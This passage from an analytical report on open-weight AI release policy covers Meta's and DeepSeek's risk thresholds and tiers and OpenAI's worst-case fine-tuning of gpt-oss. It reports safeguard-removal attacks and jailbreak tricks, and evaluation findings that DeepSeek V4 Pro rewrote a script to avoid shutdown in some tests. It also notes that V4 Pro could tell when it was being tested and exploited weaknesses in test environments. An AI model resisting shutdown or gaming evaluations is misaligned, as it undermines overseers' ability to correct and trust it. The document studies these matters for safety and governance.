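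A speed-up of AI research is the only one of these triggers that bears directly on the dispute about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI would be evidence against their view. But both camps expect a moderate acceleration, because automating one part of research speeds up the whole until another part becomes the bottleneck. Only a dramatic speed-up would favour the believers, and it is hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 times the historical rate, which a sceptic could easily accept, to 3 times, which a sceptic would find much harder to explain. A company could also cross this threshold with its best internal model while the model it wanted to publish was far weaker. A measured speed-up is therefore a better reason to review all the thresholds than to block one release.

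For biological weapons, the most promising rule combines cheap tests with trials. A model that scored low on the tests could be published, and one that scored high would go to a trial instead of being blocked automatically. Sceptics would have to accept a delay only for high-scoring models, and believers would get a serious investigation of each one.

### Meta's thresholds and how they changed

Meta has written thresholds that apply directly to weights, because it publishes some models and hosts others. Meta (2025) based its first set on "threat scenarios", descriptions of how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. In April 2026, Meta replaced them with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control.

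| Level | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk: stop development | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
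| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The newer version softens the consequences at the high level less than the labels suggest, because in 2025 Meta also planned to reduce a high-risk model's danger to moderate and could then have released the model. The change at the critical level is more serious, because Meta replaced "stop development" with permission to continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels".

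At the same time, Meta made some thresholds easier to reach. Its first hacking threshold had required a model to break into a fully patched company network with the best available protection. In 2026 Meta changed this to a network with security typical of its kind. A forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, had called the hacking thresholds very high. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* had also objected that the 2025 rules covered only models with every ability an attack required, so a model that helped with one important step could fall outside the safeguards.

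The Center also asked whether a model could "uniquely" enable an attack if another model would enable it too. Meta's newer rules partly resolve this by covering outcomes that people could not achieve without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer makes Meta's own model look safer at the high risk level. This threshold is absolute, unlike those that compare a model with models already public.

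Meta sets numerical thresholds for hacking. It starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. A model can reach 75% even if only 13% of its attempts succeed, because its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%. Meta treats a model that reaches 75% in any category as high risk until it has finished harder tests, and won't deploy the model in the meantime. The model stays at high risk if, for example, it can take over a realistic company network in at least one of ten attempts without setting off an alarm. Kimi K3 managed one success in ten in the British and American tests, but the simulated network may have been easier than Meta's.

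A threshold's reliance on "mitigations" is its weak point when the weights are published. In biology, Meta's illustrative standard is that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests on one test, and at least 40% when the tester uses known tricks to get round its refusals. If each trick worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tried three would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Meta might notice the attempts on its own service, but not on a downloaded copy. It says that for open releases it will consider adversaries who can retrain the model. Read strictly, this prevents it from publishing a high-risk model unless the safeguards survive retraining.

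### The thresholds that models have reached

In 2024, Karnofsky thought even the best models were probably not close to his weapons tripwire. By 2025, several companies could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make weapons.

In 2026, Meta also could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from Muse Spark or Muse Spark Contemplating when it tested them without safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. By July it could not rule out high risk in hacking either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta released all three models because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. For the first two, that judgement was about a chat service that Meta runs itself.

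Then, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds of a newer framework. The model runs on two high-end desktop computers, so some users can run it themselves, without a hosting company that could add its own safeguards.

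Meta did not say in the announcement whether version 1.2 would have counted as high risk without the safety training. Its dangerous abilities might have been weaker than version 1.1's, the training might have survived Meta's attempts to undo it, or the newer framework might have a more lenient threshold. Either of the first two would be a good reason to publish. The third would mean the threshold had moved when a model reached it, which is what a believer would fear most.

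For its 2025 release of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* reports that this version was still weaker than o3, a hosted model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" threshold. Sceptics and believers could both check that reasoning, though they might disagree about whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous.

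These cases also show how much the burden of proof matters. Meta's models counted as high risk because the company could not rule out that they could guide a novice through making a weapon, although nobody had shown that they could. That is a sensible standard for safeguards on a hosted model, which are fairly easy to add. As a standard for releasing weights, it becomes stricter whenever models saturate the easy tests, because developers used to rule out the danger by showing that their models failed those tests. Without harder tests, the false-alarm rate would approach 100%, and the threshold would amount to a ban on releasing weights.

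### Who sets the threshold

Sceptics may suspect that believers have set the thresholds to suit themselves. Karnofsky acknowledges that companies published their early thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He developed his own list with people from AI companies and government safety institutes, and with specialists who help design tests for dangerous abilities, all of whom already worked on these risks. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which would gain from limits on open-weight competitors.

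Believers, by contrast, worry that Meta will underrate the risk of its own models. Its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level, and Meta has a reason to find its models safe enough because it wants to publish them.

Karnofsky replies that thresholds should eventually rest on public analysis, including the views of the general public, because deciding which catastrophes justify costly precautions is partly a question of values. His dollar figures help, since a sceptic can dispute an estimate of $100 billion more easily than a phrase such as "severe harm". Both sides could also approve each trial in advance and write down which results would change their minds. The two sides in the joint essay have made a start by working together on measures that would show which of their two futures is arriving.

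### Thresholds that warn too late

A believer may agree on which ability to measure and still think the threshold is too high. Published weights need a safety margin based on how much people could later improve the model.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some agreed measure. If fine-tuning and better tools could later raise a published model's score by 10%, the threshold for release should be about 91, and if they could raise it by 50%, it should be about 67. A sceptic who expected the smaller gain and a believer who expected the larger one would disagree only about releasing models scoring between 67 and 91. They could narrow that range by measuring how much people had improved earlier open models.

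Karnofsky concedes that his approach may not be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent, and that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. He adds that if progress is fast, nobody should assume the tests and safeguards will be good enough in time.

### A way back to release

Most thresholds specify when a developer must hold back, but not when it must publish. Under its 2026 framework, Meta may deploy a model that stays below its thresholds, but it may also consider other factors. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. A sceptic who accepts thresholds on these terms gets no definite commitment to publish in return.

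A two-sided commitment would fix this by requiring developers to publish a model's weights within, say, 90 days if the model stayed below every threshold. Suppose developers would otherwise publish only half of the models that pass. With a 2% false-alarm rate, this duty would raise the threshold's value to the public in the slow future from 4.9 to 9.8. That gain of 4.9 is larger than the 2.8 the public would gain if the false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 2%.

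Companies that sell hosted access would be unlikely to sign, and a law that forced them to give their models away would face fierce opposition. Making a developer publish a model would also be risky if its own staff had found a danger that the tests didn't cover. A more practical version would instead bar government agencies from delaying or blocking the release of a model that had passed the tests, while still letting developers keep it private.

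Sceptics could also ask for a sunset clause, under which a threshold expires after two years unless an agreed body renews it based on new evidence, such as a trial with novices. In the example of the ten models, a developer that published two a year would have to hold back four before a misplaced threshold expired. The public would get those four late, whereas without the clause it would never get seven of the ten.

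A believer would worry that officials might let a sound threshold expire through neglect or under pressure from companies. One answer is to tie its expiry to defences as well as to a date. As Karnofsky points out, the danger from a model that can advise on weapons depends partly on how hard it is to get the materials. A biological threshold could therefore rise once companies that make synthetic DNA reliably screened their orders and testers had confirmed that a novice with the model's help could not evade the screening.

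## Release rules tied to what is already public

Under a reference-based rule, the developer compares a new model with the best one that anyone can already download and asks what publishing the new one would add. The standard changes automatically when someone publishes a stronger model, whereas a capability threshold stays the same until someone revises it.

### When a release adds nothing

In the invented release decision, publishing scored +10 in the slow future and −60 in the fast one. Those scores were for a model with no public equivalent. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, users have something similar, so publishing another might bring a benefit of only 1 in the slow future. It might also do almost no extra harm in the fast one. Publishing then scores +1 and 0, while holding scores 0 in both. Because publishing is better in the slow future and no worse in the fast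 one, the sceptic and the believer can agree to publish without discussing when AGI will come.

The sceptic and the believer stop agreeing once the new model adds to the harm. Suppose it raised the harm in the fast future by 5%, or 3 units. Publishing would then be worth (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, which is better than holding only if p is below 25%. The sceptic, who puts p at 1%, would publish, and the believer, who puts it at 60%, would not.

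The rule also works only if developers count just the models that are already available. A developer that also counts models it expects rivals to publish can justify almost any release. For example, two companies with equally dangerous models could each publish theirs on the grounds that the other was about to.

### From marginal risk to a release rule

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the reasoning behind such rules in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined marginal risk as the added risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies, such as web search". Their framework has six steps: naming a threat, estimating how large it is without open models, listing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considering how easily people could defend against the added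 risk, and stating the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers found that earlier studies had covered different steps under different assumptions, and that nobody had enough evidence to say how much risk open models added.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in its July 2024 report on open weights, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had requested. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to leave open weights alone for now while building its ability to collect, evaluate and act on evidence. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) had asked for slightly more. It proposed "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in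 proportion to the risk of a release, together with a general preference for openness.

None of this told a developer when to publish, because a release rule also needs a baseline to compare the new model against. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues included closed models in their baseline. The risk added by publishing a model that matches a hosted one then depends on how well another company polices its customers. Publishing adds little risk if criminals can already use the hosted model freely, but a lot if that company is good at catching them. Comparing the new model only with downloadable ones avoids this difficulty, since nobody polices their use.

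OpenAI seems to have partly used closed models as its baseline when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says that OpenAI approved the release in part because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of a systemic-risk policy that uses both baselines. The fullest account is a Chinese news report, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying decision-makers whose choices have major effects. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself,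 seeking power, and resisting changes to its goals, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026).

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers in each domain.

| Tier | The model's ability in that domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
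| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A model's overall ranking does not affect its tier. This is sensible, because a model that is mediocre in general could still be the best one available for designing toxins. Assessing each domain separately also makes the stricter tiers more common than they may seem. If a new model had an independent 30% chance of matching the best downloadable model in each of the four domains, it would have a 76% chance of reaching L2 or L3 in at least one. The real figure would be lower, because a model that is strong in one domain is often strong in others.

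The tiers determine how closely DeepSeek examines a model, and for L2 and L3 the red lines are supposed to determine whether the risk is acceptable. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is separate from the open-weight framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains that five red lines cover the four domains, and that each takes into account where people would use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do.

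DeepSeek also assesses each model separately for hosted access and for download, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. In both cases it asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the second question is there because a model that can deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but much less so for a downloaded one, because fine-tuning can change what the model is inclined to do.

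凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Removing the ability would suit almost everyone if it worked, since users would still have the model's other abilities. Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to 观察者网. But removing or reducing an ability helps only if people who download the model can't cheaply restore it.

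### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, one day after it went up, but gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting or reconsidering the document, so these tiers may not apply to its next release.

Outsiders could check the boundary between L1 and L2 by downloading both models and testing them. They could not check the safety margin that an L3 model needs, even though L3 releases are the ones that believers worry about most. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. Experts could honestly disagree about whether the same results showed a sufficient margin.

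DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each release. The card will confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment and name the domains covered. It will also summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the decision. As 程 describes the required contents, DeepSeek does not have to state the tier. Adding each domain's tier would take DeepSeek very little effort and would let others challenge that tier.

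The frontier comparison is also hard to make fairly, because DeepSeek can test its own model without safeguards but can reach its American rivals' models only through services that refuse many dangerous requests. Those models may then look weaker than they are. That error would at least be on the cautious side, because it would push DeepSeek's models up into L3. The boundary would also shift if a rival withdrew its best model from sale, even though DeepSeek's own model would be no more dangerous than before.

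Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The policy also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. That should help, but the committee still includes people whose work depends on releasing products.

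A more basic gap is that the tiers compare only ability, when a release can also change how many people have access to that ability. Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips. If K3 were the strongest downloadable model, a slightly weaker model that ran on a laptop would count as L1, even though it would make nearly the same ability available to many more people. It would be better to compare a new model with the strongest one its users could already run.

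### Ten small steps

A developer that looks only at the last public model can't see how much more capable public models have become over many releases. If a rule lets anyone publish a model up to 5% more capable than the best public one, the first release can raise the best public capability by 5%, and the next developer's 5% is measured from that new level.

| Release | Public best afterwards (start = 100) | Added by this release | Total rise |
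|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 9 | 155 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

After ten releases, the best public model is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as capable as at the start, though no release added more than 5%. If models become dangerous at 1.5 times the starting level, the ninth release is the first to cross that threshold, yet it is allowed under the rule on the same grounds as the first. Ten different companies, all acting in good faith, could produce this rise.

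DeepSeek's L1 is safer than this because it covers only models below the public best. If every developer published only such models, the public best would rise only through testing errors. A model that is really 3% better than the public best might score slightly worse by chance, and ten mistakes like that would raise the public best by 34%. Mistakes in the other direction don't offset this, because they send harmless models for extra checks but don't lower the public best.

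L2 has the opposite problem because it doesn't limit how much a single release can raise the level of the best downloadable model. One release could raise it to just below the best hosted model, which in hacking would mean about half a year of progress at once. Only the red-line analysis and the committee could prevent this.

The problem comes from the fixed allowance, and weighing each release's marginal risk against its benefit would avoid it. In the example with two futures, the first 5% step adds 3 units of harm in the fast future and the tenth adds about 4.7, because each step builds on a larger total. If every step brings a benefit of 1 in the slow future, someone who puts p at 20% would support the first six releases and oppose the seventh. A developer that checked only whether each step added less than 5 units would approve all ten, which together add about 38.

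Releasing models in small steps also has a benefit, because people can see how others misuse a slightly stronger model before anyone publishes the next one. Whether they learn enough depends on the time between releases. Investigators would have six months to notice a new kind of attack if there were two releases a year, but only about five weeks if there were ten. People who expect rapid progress therefore have less reason to find small steps reassuring.

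### Limiting the total rise

One remedy is to count the cumulative contribution as well as the marginal one. According to 程, DeepSeek says it records both, along with each harm's severity and likelihood, and the uncertainty and its source. But recording a total doesn't limit releases unless DeepSeek would stop a release when the total reached some threshold, and published accounts of the policy include no threshold. They also don't show when the count starts or whether it includes other companies' releases.

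If ten companies each published one of the ten models and counted only their own contribution, each would record a rise of just 5%. The count should therefore start from the public level on an agreed date and include everyone's releases since then. With a total allowance of 25%, the first four releases would pass, bringing the rise to 22%, but the fifth would not. Somebody would then have to decide when to start a new count. People who doubt that AGI is close might want to restart it after two years without serious harm, while those who expect AGI soon might want to wait until defences had improved.

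A fixed ceiling is simpler. With the danger level at 150, a ceiling of 135 would leave a margin of 10%. It would allow the sixth release, at 134, but not the seventh, at 141. A ceiling brings back all the difficulties of choosing a capability threshold, but with the relative rule also in place they come up less often, because most models never come close to the ceiling.

DeepSeek's red lines are meant to work as a ceiling of this kind, but L1 models are exempt from red-line analysis. If another company published a model at 160, DeepSeek could treat one at 155 as L1 and publish it after only the standard assessment. Someone who cares only about marginal risk would find this reasonable, since people already have a more dangerous model. A believer could reply that the first model might be hard to run, or that hosting platforms might agree to remove it while few people had copies. Requiring a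 red-line analysis for every model above some fixed level, whatever its tier, would end this exemption for the models above that level.

A yearly limit on how much the public best can rise would mainly help defenders. If developers could raise it by only two 5% steps a year, it would pass 150 in the fifth year, compared with nine months at one step a month. A sceptic could accept this limit more easily than a ceiling because it delays models without banning them. But one developer can't impose it on the rest, and companies would race each year to use up the allowance first. If closed models improved by 50% a year from the same starting level while the public best rose by only 10%, closed models would be about 2.5 times as capable after three years.

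All three remedies need a scale on which percentage improvements can be compared. Ordinary test scores don't work, because a model that already scores 95% can't improve by 5% twice. Months of progress might be a better unit. AISI and Epoch AI already estimate by how many months open models trail closed ones in hacking, so a regulator could limit how many months of progress a single release adds, or how many the public gains in a year.

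### Keeping open models behind the frontier

Some supporters of openness have the opposite complaint, that comparisons with existing models will always keep open models behind closed ones. An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers made this case, arguing that OpenAI and Meta were converging on an unspoken policy of opening only models that were behind the frontier. It argued that if the best AI becomes essential to the economy, workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent it from a handful of companies. As a sign of what people do when they can adapt a model themselves, it cited the modified versions that developers had already shared, including more than 140,000 built on Meta's Llama models and 160,000 on Alibaba's Qwen.

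The commentary recommended that regulators permit open models by default and restrict them only if strong evidence showed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. Part of its evidence is now out of date. It said that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, but the best hosted models have since become far better at hacking. Its economic argument is now stronger, because the more useful the best models are, the more people lose by being unable to adapt or inspect them.

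The two sides are closer than the complaint suggests. AI Frontiers was willing to require outside evaluation of frontier models before release and a documented decision that considers foreseeable risks. It also criticised researchers who called for "precautionary friction", which it took to mean an enforced gap between closed and open releases. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group had used the phrase to mean small delays and tests. A month-long test delays an open model's release by a month, but an enforced gap would apply even to a model that had passed every test.

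Whether a reference-based rule creates a permanent gap depends on its wording. If all developers promised never to publish anything stronger than the public best, open models would improve only when somebody broke the promise, and careful developers would always follow careless ones. DeepSeek's version allows much more. An L2 model can come close to the frontier, and even an L3 model can go public if it is far enough from every red line. In a domain where the best hosted models are still fairly harmless, the rule need not hold open models back at all.

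DeepSeek might still keep its strongest models on its own servers, since a committee that is unsure about a margin can decline to approve the release. In the invented release decision, waiting one period reduced the value of publishing a harmless model from 10 to 8, so a sceptic would lose 2 on each new model if the lag were permanent. Small companies would also never have the best model to build on.

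The rule would look especially unfair if progress stalled, as some sceptics expect. Open models would catch up with the frontier and reach L3, even though closed models of the same ability might have been on sale for years without causing a disaster. Sceptics could ask to exempt any ability that hosted models had offered for, say, two years. Believers could fairly object that monitoring might be why nothing went wrong. As a compromise, two years of hosted use could trigger a new red-line analysis, with a deadline and published reasons, instead of an automatic release.

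How much a lag matters to someone who expects AGI soon depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability doubles every year, a model four months behind the best one is about 79% as capable. If it doubles every two months, as it might once AI is doing most AI research, a model four months behind is only a quarter as capable. Someone who expects AGI soon but mainly fears misuse, or copies that nobody can switch off, would welcome that gap.

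A believer would be worse off if they mainly fear that a few companies will gain too much power, or that one of those companies will lose control of its own AI. Outside researchers would study models that had little in common with the dangerous ones, and defenders would have tools a quarter as good as those inside the companies. Giving outside researchers deep access to hosted models would make up for part of this loss without publishing any weights, but it would not help a country that fears losing access to those models without notice.

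## Testing a model as its downloaders could change it

Capability thresholds, staged release and DeepSeek's tiers all depend on tests of what a model can do. In the invented release decision, gated release was better than withholding the weights only if the test missed fewer than one in six dangerous models. Evaluators of a hosted model can test the service that customers will use, but evaluators of an open-weight model also have to consider the versions other people will make after the release.

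### Four changes to allow for

| What may happen later | What a host can do about it | What testers must do before the weights go out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the safeguards | Keep screening requests on its own servers | Test the model without screening or refusals |
| Someone trains the model further | Refuse to allow it, or inspect the training data | Train the model for the dangerous task themselves |
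| Someone adds tools | Watch how customers use them and close accounts | Supply a browser, a terminal and specialist software |
| Someone finds a better way to use the model | Test again, then restrict or withdraw the model | Leave a margin for gains that nobody has seen yet |

Tse and colleagues point out that asking a model questions gives only a lower bound on what a modified version could do. Testers can estimate the worst case better by modifying the model themselves, which requires full access to the weights. The gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them also tends to grow with the model's size, so tests that ignore modification are more misleading for larger models.

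In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough further training can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the realistic aim is to make doing so too much trouble for most people. Testers therefore have to estimate how much money, skill and time an attacker would need.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. The company assumed an attacker who knew machine learning well, could collect dangerous training data, and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

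That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $8.4 million, which the richest attacker in the assumed range could afford.

The researchers first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. Afterwards it refused almost none, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They taught the biology version to search the web and trained it on expert material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. The hacking version trained on 264 security puzzles, using a terminal and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

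They compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models. In biology, they also compared them with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but they did not give those models the same hostile training, so this comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add.

In biology, the worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests another open model came close. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one test of this skill, no model reached the 42% median score of scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran further tests, found that the worst-case versions performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

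In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The original model hadn't refused the hacking tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. No model, including o3, could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program might be able to try that often, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

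OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then published the weights. It considered the added risk small but warned that its measurements were noisy and that small increases could add up over many releases.

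### What the reviewers could and could not check

The biology result depended heavily on one test. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, the test with the 42% median, so a model's score on it could decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. In response, OpenAI added training material on the same skill and a second test with unpublished procedures.

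METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 but can't tell how close either model came to the level that would have stopped the release.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively for its own work and then publishing the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

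METR and two other outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to rerun every test with a set-up that tries several answers and picks the best, because it expected little gain.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by a standard that shifts as other models change, relied on its own framework and had no outside oversight. The first objection is only partly right, because OpenAI also used a level that didn't depend on other models. But OpenAI kept that level secret, which strengthens the other two objections. The paper also says that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Despite its faults, OpenAI's study gave critics much more to examine than those releases did.

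### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much can depend on guardrails, the protections a provider adds around a model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says that it agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests. But Concordia AI also works with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models.

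The assessment covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Sixteen of its 36 evaluations tested ability, 13 tested how the model tends to behave and seven tested resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests, though this doesn't show that it could help with every stage of making a weapon.

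The model's behaviour was more worrying. When testers used attacks that adapted to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. The improvement was largest in biology, so testing the guarded service would be especially misleading about what a downloader could get in that field. In one set of tests on loss of control, the model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

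Concordia AI tested the model only through an online interface and did not train it to be more dangerous. The results without guardrails are closer to what a downloader would get than the guarded results are, but they are not the worst case. V4 Pro would apparently fall into the lowest of DeepSeek's tiers, where the checks are lightest, but a fine-tuned version might not. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek's new policy requires a test without external guardrails before the company releases any weights, but it mentions no hostile training of the kind OpenAI did.

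The assessment also came out 105 days after DeepSeek launched this version, too late for outsiders who wanted to judge the model before it was in use. It is still useful for judging the next model.

### Safeguards that survive publication

A developer can make the worst case less bad by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

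The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Filtering held up more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a second group that also found filtering far harder to undo.

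However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which each model had trained. An attacker with a budget in the millions could afford much more training on a model of that size, if they could find enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

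OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several sets of biology data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. This may be because about half the material in those sets remained. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole technical fields, and less well for narrow scientific topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It's unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

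Safeguards added after the main training have done worse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, including five with special defences. At least one attack on each model made it much more willing to answer harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Developers often report that such defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside researchers have found that even the best last only several hundred.

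Someone who expects AGI soon should put little trust in a new safeguard until someone other than the developer has tried to remove it. Someone who doubts that AGI is near also has a reason to want good filtering of training data, because a model that never learned the dangerous material might pass a test that would otherwise block its release.

### Why a test passes a dangerous model

Testers may fail to get the best out of a model, which researchers call weak elicitation. The size of this error varies widely. On one set of biology questions, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Testers who had tried only the published version would have missed this ability. But in hacking, none of the additional methods that OpenAI tried raised the score by more than four points. OpenAI still describes its hacking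 results as probable lower bounds, because someone else might find a better method.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Concordia AI often saw signs that V4 Pro could tell this on two well-known tests, including one on resistance to shutdown, and advises caution about those results. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaved better because it noticed the test, or too high if it treated the test as an artificial puzzle. Correcting the figure would require knowing how much the model's awareness changed its behaviour, which Concordia AI does not estimate.

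Training a model hard for a task, as OpenAI did, should make it less likely to hide its ability, because the training rewards success. Such training doesn't help much with tests of how a model tends to behave, since it changes the behaviour that testers want to measure.

Third, tests can miss improvements made after the release decision. OpenAI's researchers had only the methods available in 2025, and they acknowledged that teams of AI agents, specialist software or restoring the filtered documents might have made gpt-oss more capable. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so better tools alone might make a model much more capable. OpenAI measured what one team could achieve before release, which is a poor guide to what thousands of people could achieve over several years.

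Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' abilities until OpenAI fixed it. V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Testers may also block a harmless model because they assume an attacker far more skilled than any likely to appear.

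### How large a margin

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. Evaluators could base the margin on how much downloaders improved earlier open models.

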